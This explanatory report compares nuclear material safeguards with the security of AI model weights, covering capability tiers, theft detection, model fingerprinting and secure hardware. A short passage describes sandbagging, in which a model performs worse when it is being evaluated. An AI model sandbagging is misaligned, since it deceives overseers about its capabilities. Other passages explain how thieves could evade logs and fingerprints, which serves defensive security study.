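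Anthropic's tiers used to be tied more closely to security. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Under that version, Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard, which included controls on access to weights, once models reached certain capability thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers the standard had to stop.

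The February 2026 rewrite introduced public roadmaps of safety goals and reports on the risks of all deployed models. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, lists security among the roadmap's goals and describes how the policy now separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations to the industry. A roadmap goal is a weaker trigger than a rule that requires a given security standard once a model reaches a capability threshold. The goal can still lead to strong protection if the company pursues it, but another lab or government cannot infer that protection from the model's tier.

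The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI instead requires developers who sign it to define a security goal that names the attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Developers must take their models' current and expected capabilities into account, but the final code lets them choose the goal. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with the code and with California law.

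METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on an earlier draft of the code. The framework is not binding, but it shows clearly how a capability tier can determine the security required, because it ties tiers directly to RAND's levels. The developer must reach SL3 before developing a model that could match states' cyberattacks at a competitive cost, or substantially help non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. A model that could substantially automate AI research requires SL4 or higher, although METR notes that nobody has yet developed such protection.

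### Classifying plutonium and GPT-6 Astra

Suppose an operator has 3 kg of separated plutonium. The operator weighs it and measures how much plutonium it contains, which isotopes are present and how much radiation it emits. If the plutonium-238 content is below 80 per cent and the radiation is below the limit, the category depends only on the quantity. Three kilograms is above the 2 kg threshold for Category I, so the material belongs in that category, and a measurement error of a few grams would not change the result.

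The classification depends on measurements that a regulator can repeat and on a limit that states agreed on long before this plutonium existed, not on the operator's opinion of terrorists' skills. States had to make such judgments when they set the limit, and the limit may be wrong, but everyone who uses the table gets the same answer.

OpenAI took several weeks to classify GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, the company classified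 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

Before assigning that grade, someone has to decide whether the systems in the tests resemble real critical systems, how many count as "many", and when an attack is new. The framework also defines the Critical threshold for a model equipped with tools, so the grade applies to the weights together with the software the testers supplied. OpenAI ran the evaluations and made the decision. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management can reject the recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

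OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, and a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that brings restrictions. But another laboratory could test the same weights under its own policy and place them in a different tier without making a mistake.

### Why a model's grade depends on its testers

Elicitation is testers' term for getting a model to show what it can do. One simple technique is to let the model try a task many times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, 50 tries with the same weights will produce at least one success about 92 per cent of the time. An attacker who can recognise a success benefits from all 50 tries, so a test with one try would underestimate the danger.

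In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its capability evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as repeated attempts and prompts to reason step by step, which could have led it to underestimate its models. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. The company had also planned a safety margin so that a test would give warning before a model six times larger in scale crossed a threshold, but it found that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods.

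Further training can add abilities after a model is tested, and a thief can modify stolen weights as freely as users modify an open-weight model. A grade for weight security should therefore reflect what a skilled thief could get the model to do after some work. METR suggests keeping hazardous chemical and biological data out of a model's training to hold it below a dangerous tier. Like diluting uranium, this should lower the grade only if a thief would find it hard to reverse. If a small amount of extra training restored the missing ability, the model would be more like fresh MOX, from which a capable thief could separate the plutonium.

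A model may also perform worse in a test than in use. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model does it because it is being evaluated. The weight of plutonium, by contrast, does not change during an inspection. OpenAI plans to find methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability.

METR warns that scores on public cybersecurity and biology tests do not map clearly onto the capacity to cause harm, so even a good score needs interpretation. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In response, it decided to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting to be sure that they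 had crossed the threshold.

### When a grade is too low

A model graded too low gets weaker protection than it needs, and the error may become apparent only months later, when someone builds better tools around the model or finds a better way to prompt it. The lab can then strengthen protection for its own copies, but not for any copy stolen in the meantime.

The timing of tests makes this worse. A thief can copy the weights at any point in training, but the developer learns what the finished model can do only near the end. METR's sample therefore requires security to be in place before the developer trains a model that would reach a tier, so the developer has to predict the tier. If the developer waited for the test result, the most capable version would have only the old protection while the developer upgraded security.

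Nuclear grades can also be too low for years. The rules assumed that used fuel was radioactive enough to protect itself from theft, until studies of how quickly thieves could work undermined that assumption. The radiation measurements were accurate, but the limit above which fuel counted as self-protecting was wrong. Because the limit was published, critics could identify the error and regulators could correct it for all similar fuel. Outsiders have much less chance of finding such an error when an AI lab keeps its test conditions private.

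### What a common grading scheme would have to fix

Labs that wanted to recognise one another's grades would need common thresholds and a common baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares the biological help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, and the research help with the work of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. Different measures of harm also lead to different tiers. In METR's sample, a chemical or biological attack is mass-casualty if it kills more than 100 people, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

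The labs would also have to agree on how to test models. The rules should specify which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, how much further training the testers give it and whether they remove its safeguards. The rules should also require a new test whenever a change in tools or training could raise the grade. Some test tasks would have to remain secret so that developers could not train for them, and a shared testing body could hold them.

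Someone other than the developer should confirm the result. Nuclear operators measure their own material, but a regulator can measure it again. Anthropic's policy has moved a little in this direction. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request external review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In a common scheme, the members would also need to trust the reviewers, and any reviewer with access to the weights could steal them.

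Each tier should then require a named level of security, regardless of what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework left room to release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. That provision concerns release, and a similar one for weight security would make sense only if the rival had published its weights. If the rival only sells access to its model, both companies' weights are still worth stealing.

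Grading models could start with a measurable quantity, such as the computing power used in training. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 already exceeded this limit. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins and have the protection ready in time. But computing power is a crude guide to capability, so such a limit has the same weakness as the nuclear table and would treat very different models alike.

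The best arrangement would probably use both computing power and tests. Planned computing power would set a minimum level of protection before training, and tests could raise it. A developer that wanted a lower level would need outside reviewers to agree that the model was less dangerous than expected from its computing power. If the tests could not rule out a higher tier, the developer would apply that tier's protection until it had better evidence. The developer would sometimes waste money protecting a harmless model, but it could relax the protection later, whereas it could not recover a stolen copy.

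## Finding out that something has been stolen

Guards and locks sometimes fail, so owners also need a way to detect theft. Nuclear operators do this partly by checking their records against the material they have, which works because stolen plutonium is missing from the store. Someone who steals model weights can copy them and leave the original file in place, so an AI lab has to look for other signs of theft.

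### How operators balance the books

The IAEA (2022) sets out the method in its glossary of safeguards terms. An operator first divides a site into material balance areas. Staff must be able to measure everything that crosses an area's boundary and everything inside it. At the start of an accounting period, usually a year, they measure all the material in the area to get the beginning physical inventory (PB). During the period they record increases (X), such as deliveries, and decreases (Y), such as shipments and measured waste. The opening amount plus the increases minus the decreases is the book inventory, which is what ought to be there. At the end of the period staff measure everything again (PE). The gap between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

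MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. The book inventory is 520 kg. If staff measure 517 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. The 517 kg becomes the opening figure for the next year, so the 3 kg difference will not appear in later years' accounts unless someone adds up the MUF over several years.

In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, staff only have to count and identify the items. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. To hide a theft, a thief would have to leave a dummy in place of the stolen assembly or falsify the records. Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment. Their MUF is rarely zero, and it can be negative, which means staff measured more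 than the books show.

The IAEA publishes the error it expects when an operator compares its measured nuclear material with its records. The expected error is 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent at a plutonium fuel plant and 1 per cent at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. At a separate store for waste, it is 25 per cent.

### How much has to be missing

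The IAEA measures losses against the significant quantity, the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the significant quantity includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, so it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, although commentators often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA also adopted 4 kg, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is short of money, so member states treat any change to the figure as a political question.

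### A year at a large reprocessing plant

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1 per cent of that fuel, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards project at the plant, calculated that a measurement error of 1 per cent makes the annual plutonium balance uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities (quoted in Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*).

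An inspector who sees a shortfall therefore has to decide whether it is a theft or an error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg. The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. To keep to that, the inspector should raise the alarm only when the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, which is 132 kg. But a true loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the true loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the resulting formula:

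smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

For Rokkasho this is 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated 246 kg in 1990, which implies about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year.

If someone took 8 kg over the year, the alarm would have about a 6 per cent chance of going off, compared with 5 per cent if nobody took anything. Lyman argues that people have accepted more false alarms for security since the attacks of 11 September 2001, as at airports, and that inspectors should too. Accepting more false alarms would help detect large losses but not small ones. An inspector who raised the alarm at any shortfall would do so in half of the years when nothing was taken, and would still detect an 8 kg loss only 54 per cent of the time. Kuperman and colleagues add that operators who get too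 many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the system.

Balancing the books more often would help much more. If the plant worked evenly through the year, about 154 kg of plutonium would pass through each week, and an error of 1 per cent would be about 1.5 kg. The smallest detectable loss in one week would be about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. This leaves out the error in measuring what is already in the tanks and pipes, so the real figure would be higher. Miller recommended weekly balances, but a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore estimate part of the inventory with instruments while the plant is running, and one such system at Rokkasho had an error of 6 per cent. A thief could also spread the theft of 8 kg over a year by taking 154 g a week, which is a tenth of the weekly error.

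### Shortfalls that took years to explain

Some plant operators have gone years without being able to account for all their plutonium. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, which opened in 1988, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the sealed boxes where workers handled it. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. It wanted the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, and then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than a significant quantity.

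Estimates have been wrong in the other direction too. Kuperman and colleagues report that when a French plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected about 8 kg of plutonium to be left in the equipment. Five years later, a clean-up crew had already collected 22 kg and expected as much as 39 kg. Nobody has shown that anyone stole plutonium from either plant, but a theft could have looked the same in the accounts.

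At the THORP reprocessing plant in Britain, the accountants found a loss, but late. A pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than 23 significant quantities. Several of the safety detectors that should have detected the leak were not working. The plant's safeguards department took eight months to spot a discrepancy between what the plant should have received and what it measured, and workers took another month to find the leak. Four years earlier, the company and its European inspectors had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as "fully operational".

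Kuperman and Lyman are critics of the reprocessing industry and chose cases that support their argument. Even so, Johnson's own calculation shows how large the measurement error is, and she called for additional checks because of it. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, but cameras cannot monitor the pipes and tanks that make up much of a reprocessing plant.

### The Luch theft

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, knew how to keep a theft within the losses his employer expected. He had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a nuclear research centre in Podolsk, near Moscow. His job was to weigh highly enriched uranium, account for it and hand it out to research teams. In 1992 inflation wiped out the value of his salary, and he read a newspaper article about thieves who had taken 1,200 g of uranium.

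Smirnov explained his method in Frontline's 1996 interview *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. The plant wrote off about 3 per cent of the uranium as "irretrievable losses", such as spills. Smirnov worked carefully and lost less than that, so he reckoned he could keep about 1 per cent a month without anyone noticing. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he put roughly 60 g into a glass vial and carried it out in his bag. There were no radiation detectors at the exits. He emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony at home, and the next day he put it with the plant's waste for burning.

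Camp writes in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that Smirnov removed material 25 to 30 times, and she calls the 3 per cent limit unusually high. She puts the total he took at 1 per cent of the facility's material, while Smirnov described what he could take each month. In both accounts, the theft fell within the accepted losses. Zaitseva and Steinhausler also write that he took amounts below the detection limits.

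Smirnov stopped after a few months because he had passed the amount in the article and his nerves were failing. Investigators later weighed 1,538 g of uranium, enriched to about 90 per cent. It contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, enough for Category II but only about an eighteenth of a significant quantity. An accounting system that could reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity would probably still have missed the theft. Camp suggests that security staff set much lower loss limits than those meant to catch a state making a bomb, because even a few grams in the hands of terrorists may be an unacceptable risk.

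The police caught him by luck while investigating a different theft. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* reports that they arrested Smirnov at the Podolsk railway station on 9 October 1992. He was on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer, and he hoped to earn about $500 for a new refrigerator and stove. By his account, he had stopped to greet some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from a factory, and he was taken in with them. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* instead reports that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch.

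Potter and Sokova (2002) call this the first significant case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union, though it may only be the first that anyone discovered. In CBS News' *Russia Admits Losing Nuke Materials*, the head of Russia's nuclear regulator said facilities had recorded losses of nuclear material, "but what the quantity is is another question".

Better accounting would have made the theft harder, but simpler measures would probably have stopped it. Camp recommends the two-person rule and radiation monitors at the doors. The plant could also have had one person handle the uranium and another keep the records. Smirnov did both, so nobody had an independent record to check his figures against.

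### The same balance for a copied file

Now suppose that a lab keeps one copy of a model's weights. Over the year it makes no further copies and sends none away. At the end of the year, staff check that the file is still there. In numbers of copies, the balance is:

MUF = (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0

This check can be far more exact than any measurement of plutonium. A program can compute a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one digit of the file changes. If the checksum matches the one from the start of the year, the whole file is intact, and the measurement error is practically zero.

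An inventory can detect a theft only if the theft removes something, and copying a file of model weights leaves the original unchanged. If spies copied the file the night before an inventory check, the check would still find nothing missing, however many copies they took.

Nuclear inventories are less reliable than people often assume, since a large plant can lose many bombs' worth of plutonium without a clear alarm. Better instruments and more frequent material balances can make such losses easier to detect, but even a perfect inventory of model weights would not reveal that someone had copied them.

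An inventory of weights can still reveal other problems. A changed checksum may mean that someone has tampered with the model. A search of the lab's machines may also find unauthorised copies. In nuclear accounting, a surplus is usually a measurement error, but an extra copy of the weights may be one that a thief has prepared to send out, so staff should treat it as a possible theft.

### Registers of authorised copies

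To recognise an extra copy, a lab has to know where the authorised ones are. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice must keep a secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold a model's weights. They must also prevent unauthorised copying to devices they do not manage, and regularly inspect their sites for unauthorised people and equipment. The code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's website about the EU's AI law, and the European Commission explains that the code's security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

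Keeping a register up to date is harder than keeping a list of plutonium containers. A lab that serves many users loads the weights onto many machines, adds machines when demand rises and makes temporary copies during maintenance. The code also covers temporary storage, so the register has to change whenever the lab moves a copy. Software can make most of these updates automatically.

A register covers only the machines that the lab can search, so it would not include a copy on a foreign intelligence service's computer. A thief who has broken into the lab's network could also hide a stolen copy from a simple checksum search by encrypting it or splitting it into pieces. The register is more useful after a leak, because it gives investigators a list of places the copy could have come from. A thief could use the same list, so the lab has good reason to keep it secure.

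### Access and transfer logs

Logs record events, such as who opened a file, when and from which machine, and how much data went where. These events correspond to the increases and decreases in a nuclear material balance. Because copying the weights doesn't reduce the stock, a lab has to monitor these events to notice a theft.

A nuclear operator can check its shipping records against what remains in the store. If someone secretly removes 50 kg, the two no longer match. An AI lab can't check its log this way, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place. If a thief copies them without creating a log entry, or deletes the entry afterwards, the lab's inventory won't show that the log is incomplete.

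The lab can partly make up for this by keeping two independent logs. The servers record what they send, and separate network equipment records how much data actually leaves. If the servers' log shows 2 gigabytes and the network log shows 900, someone should investigate. The people who administer the weights should not be able to edit either log. Smirnov's employer made this mistake by letting him do both the weighing and the bookkeeping. An egress limit makes the logs easier to compare because it reduces legitimate traffic.

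Logs also miss thefts that look like normal work. An intruder with an employee's password appears in the log as that employee, and a dishonest administrator may have permission to move the file. Someone who carries the weights out on a storage device does not use the network. Others might copy the weights from a machine's memory while it runs the model, without opening the stored file.

Someone also has to read the logs, which creates the same false alarm problem as at Rokkasho. Suppose a lab's systems make 10,000 legitimate transfers a day and its alarm software wrongly flags one in a thousand. The staff would have to investigate ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, to find perhaps one theft. If they made the software less sensitive, a careful thief could stay below the alarm threshold, as Smirnov did. Many security teams reduce this work by combining several signs, such as a large transfer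 at an unusual hour from an account that has never accessed the weights.

A log does have two advantages over an annual inventory. It can raise an alarm while the copying is still going on, early enough to cut the connection. And if an outsider tells a lab about a break-in, investigators can search the old entries for the same intruder, if the lab has kept them. Old entries are worth keeping for a long time because RAND found that advanced intruders can go unnoticed for years.

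### Recognising a stolen model by its behaviour

Finding the stolen copy is another way to discover a theft. Researchers are developing model fingerprints, features that identify a model as a serial number identifies a machine. *ForgetMark* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Intrinsic fingerprints come from the model's weights or internal workings, so checking them requires access to the suspect model's files. For the other kind, the owner trains the model to give a particular response to a secret prompt and later tests the suspect model with that prompt.

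The second method is more practical against a thief who sells access to a stolen model over the internet, because the owner can only send the model prompts and read its answers. According to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), the owner must be able to put such a fingerprint into the model and recover it from the answers alone, even after common changes to the model.

*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers a thief who has the full weights and may suspect that they contain a fingerprint, but does not know what it looks like. The thief can train the model further, store its weights with less precision or remove the less important ones, hoping to erase the fingerprint without damaging the model. The thief can also filter out strange-looking prompts, such as random strings of characters, which an ordinary user would never type. The fingerprint therefore has to use prompts that look natural,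 but that ordinary users should not enter by accident.

Hiding a planted fingerprint conflicts with making it robust. *KinGuard* (2026) calls this a "stealth-robustness paradox" and proposes to resolve it by teaching the model a body of structured knowledge instead of a single trigger. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) spreads the fingerprint across the way a model writes about a whole subject, and reports that the fingerprint can still be detected after the model is distilled into another. *ForgetMark* reports that it correctly identified every fingerprinted model, and that its fingerprint still worked after moderate further training.

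The results are encouraging, but each group tested its own method against changes it had chosen. A thief can try others, and a state can afford more than moderate retraining. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) still calls the problem a "critical unsolved challenge". It also points out that unrelated models may give identical answers to natural questions because they have learned the same public facts, so a match can be a coincidence. To prove a match to a court or a foreign government, an owner may also have to reveal the secret prompts, which the thief can then block.

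All of this assumes that the owner can send prompts to the suspect model. If an intelligence service runs the model on its own computers for its own analysts, outsiders cannot prompt it, and the developer cannot see how the service uses it. Published models present the same problem. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could detect suspicious biological work because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees, whereas a published model on a user's own hardware is much harder to observe.

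### Two leaks that became public

The best-known leaks fit this pattern. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within days someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

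In both cases the weights leaked through people or organisations that had received them with permission. A register would have listed their copies as authorised, and the developer's logs would have shown approved transfers. The Mistral case also shows that users can sometimes recognise a model by its answers, without a formal test.

But users could recognise the model only because somebody had published it. A spying state would avoid publishing a model it had stolen, because doing so would give the model to its rivals and alert the owner.

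### Recovering uranium and recovering a file

The police found three lead containers of uranium in Smirnov's bag, and investigators recovered the rest from his home, leaving him with none. The Christian Science Monitor lists other recoveries, including 1.8 kg of highly enriched uranium that two Russian naval servicemen had stolen from a base. Investigators can weigh seized material and compare it with what is missing if the records are good enough, but the records at Luch were not. Smirnov said that the plant did not know what to do with his kilogram and a half because it could no longer add the uranium to its totals.

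If the police seize a disk with stolen weights, they have proof of a theft, but they cannot know whether the disk holds the only stolen copy. The thief may have sent others abroad, and copying removes nothing from the disk. Investigators can look for traces of further copying, but finding none does not prove that none took place. A government that promises to delete a stolen model could keep another copy, and inspectors could not detect it by weighing or counting.

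Governments cannot help one another recover stolen weights the way parties to the nuclear convention help recover stolen material, though they may still arrest the thief or have public copies taken down. Early warning would be more useful. A lab that discovers a theft could tell other labs how the intruder got in, so that they can search their own logs for the same methods. It could also give the secret prompts that identify its model to a trusted body, which could use them to test suspicious services without making them public.

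## Protecting weights while they are in use

A lab cannot recover weights that a thief has copied, so it has to prevent the copying. Nuclear operators prevent theft largely by locking material away and opening the store as rarely as possible. A lab can lock up a spare copy of a model too, but the copies it makes money from have to run on ordinary working machines.

### How operators guard fissile material

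An operator keeps Category I material in a vault at the centre of the nested areas described earlier. The vault has few entrances, so guards can watch all of them and search everyone who leaves. Staff seal the containers so that they can tell if someone has opened one, and they don't have to measure the contents again while the seal is intact. Nobody works in the vault alone, and the operator checks employees' backgrounds and reliability before letting them in.

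Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, doubts that background checks and the two-person rule are enough. Terrorists could take an employee's family hostage, so anyone with access to the innermost area might become a thief, however clean their record. He proposes dividing a plant into smaller accounting areas than safeguards inspectors use and accounting for the material in each one in near real time, so that staff would notice sooner if someone was taking a little at a time. This wouldn't work for an AI lab, because copying weights doesn't reduce the stock, so a lab has to rely more heavily on the background checks and two-person rule that Kikuchi considers insufficient.

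Fissile material also spends time outside vaults. Fuel stays in a reactor's core for years, and workers at fuel plants handle plutonium as powder. Smirnov stole his uranium while he was working with it. Fissile material and weights therefore differ here in degree. But a plant operator can return to the vault any material not needed that day, and a stock of plutonium can stay there for years at little loss to its owner.

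### Why weights cannot stay in a vault

A model can answer a question or write code only when its weights have been loaded from disk into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. A lab therefore cannot lock up every copy of the weights and still have a product to sell.

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral announced in October 2026, illustrates how much memory this takes. According to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses only 49 billion at each step. Different inputs need different parameters, so a server normally keeps all of them in memory. These particular weights will not need guarding, because Mistral scheduled them for publication on 27 October.

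At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,050 GB. If each accelerator has 141 GB of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does, one copy needs at least eight accelerators, because seven hold only 987 GB. A data centre with 100,000 of these accelerators could therefore hold at most 12,500 copies.

The real number would be lower because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Eight accelerators hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 78 GB for working memory, and Large 4 accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. With 16 accelerators per copy, the maximum number of copies falls to 6,250. The previous model has 675 billion parameters and fits more easily. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* recommends one server with eight H200s.

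A thief needs only one of these copies. Each copy is split across several chips, so reading one chip's memory yields only part of the model. Someone who controls the whole server, however, can collect all the parts.

Labs also use their own models heavily. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. This work would keep weights in constant use even if Anthropic had no customers, though the number of agents is not the number of loaded copies, since one copy can serve many agents.

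### Encryption and secure chips

Encryption makes weights stored on a disk unreadable to a thief who doesn't have the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. On an ordinary server, an administrator or a hacker with administrator rights can then read them from memory.

Confidential computing uses special hardware to close most of this gap. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes processors that encrypt data before storing them in memory and decrypt them only for a computation. The data stay confidential even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. With a suitable accelerator, a lab could load a model in four steps:

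1. The accelerator sends a signed statement of the firmware it is running, using a secret key built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
2. Whoever holds the decryption key compares the statement with a list of approved firmware and releases the key if they match.
3. The accelerator blocks the host computer from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
4. It encrypts anything confidential again before the host regains access.

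NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a deployment that protects weights against an administrator who tries to read the memory and an attacker who copies files from the disk. By default, the people who administer the machines do not decide when to release the keys. Anthropic has published design principles for running models on such hardware, which can protect the weights, users' data or both.

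The protection still has gaps. The weights have to be readable somewhere inside the chip during the calculation, and manufacturers generally do not claim that their commercial designs can withstand physical attacks on the hardware. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining several permitted operations, none of which would leak them alone.

Labs rarely use only one kind of chip. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips in three companies' clouds, and that Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing. A thief can target the least protected machine that holds the weights, so a lab has to keep its most sensitive models off less protected hardware, even when that hardware is cheaper or easier to get.

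### What the SL5 Standard asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for guarding weights in use. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, and its contributors included security staff from frontier labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that labs have to plan years in advance.

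The attackers it describes have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to gain more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it.

The lab would build a network with no connection to the outside world. Its most sensitive models would run on this network in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single site. An enclave would run only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network would send requests to the model and receive answers through a narrow interface, and the enclave's hardware would limit outgoing data. Code that an AI agent writes for an experiment would run outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges.

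Many of the measures have a nuclear counterpart:

| Guarding fissile material | Closest measure in the SL5 Standard |
|---|---|
| Vault inside nested areas | Enclave on an isolated network, in a shielded building |
| Seals on containers | Chips that detect tampering and may erase their data; attestation of the firmware |
| Few entrances | Interlocking double doors for people; a narrow interface for data |
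| Two-person rule | Two authorised people present in secure areas; two to approve sensitive operations on the weights |
| Reliability checks | Five levels of vetting and monitoring |

Other measures address risks that a plutonium store does not face. Computers give off faint radio signals that a spy may be able to interpret, so the enclave's machines are kept in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and secure areas have no windows unless safety codes require them.

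The draft also borrows a distinction from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if staff have locked the secrets in approved containers, but only 5 minutes if the secrets are accessible outside them. The limit is shorter because an intruder has less to break through when material is in use. Weights in a running model are closer to the second case.

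Chipmakers would have to build much of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to control access to its own memory and to encrypt the data it exchanges with other accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host's main processor to control memory access. A lab can't add such features to a finished chip, so it has to persuade the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed. A single lab may have too little influence to do this, which gives labs a reason to agree on common requirements.

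### Two-person approval and staff vetting

The two-person rule has to be adapted somewhat for weights. A second person in a plutonium vault can see a colleague pocket a container, but an administrator can copy a file with a command that looks like routine maintenance, so the second person has to understand the command and be able to stop it. The SL5 Standard therefore supplements physical presence with dual authorisation, in which the system refuses certain operations until two people approve them. A lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. At least one of the two approvers must be a weight custodian, a member of the most heavily vetted group of staff.

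A two-person rule stops a single dishonest employee as long as the second person checks the first person's actions. It doesn't stop two employees who conspire, or one who tricks the other. Rotating the pairs makes a conspiracy harder to arrange.

Vetting is supposed to make such people rarer. Under the SL5 Standard, every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The two most sensitive levels add interviews with the employee and their referees. The lab rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitors them more closely as their access increases. Custodians also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

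A private company can investigate its employees only as far as the law allows. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company's own screening is enough against a foreign intelligence service or whether the government has to take part. They are also unsure how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow, and how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. Nevo's Institute for Progress (IFP) essay notes that labs may need exemptions from employment law and cites the NRC as a precedent. Screening, like the two-person rule, does not depend on what the employee might steal.

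Full government clearances would exclude many foreign researchers and take too long for AI companies, as Thiergart argued in a talk before the draft appeared (*Security*, 2025). The number of people with access is also growing for good reasons. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators should make the company easier to trust, but it will have to vet them as carefully as its staff.

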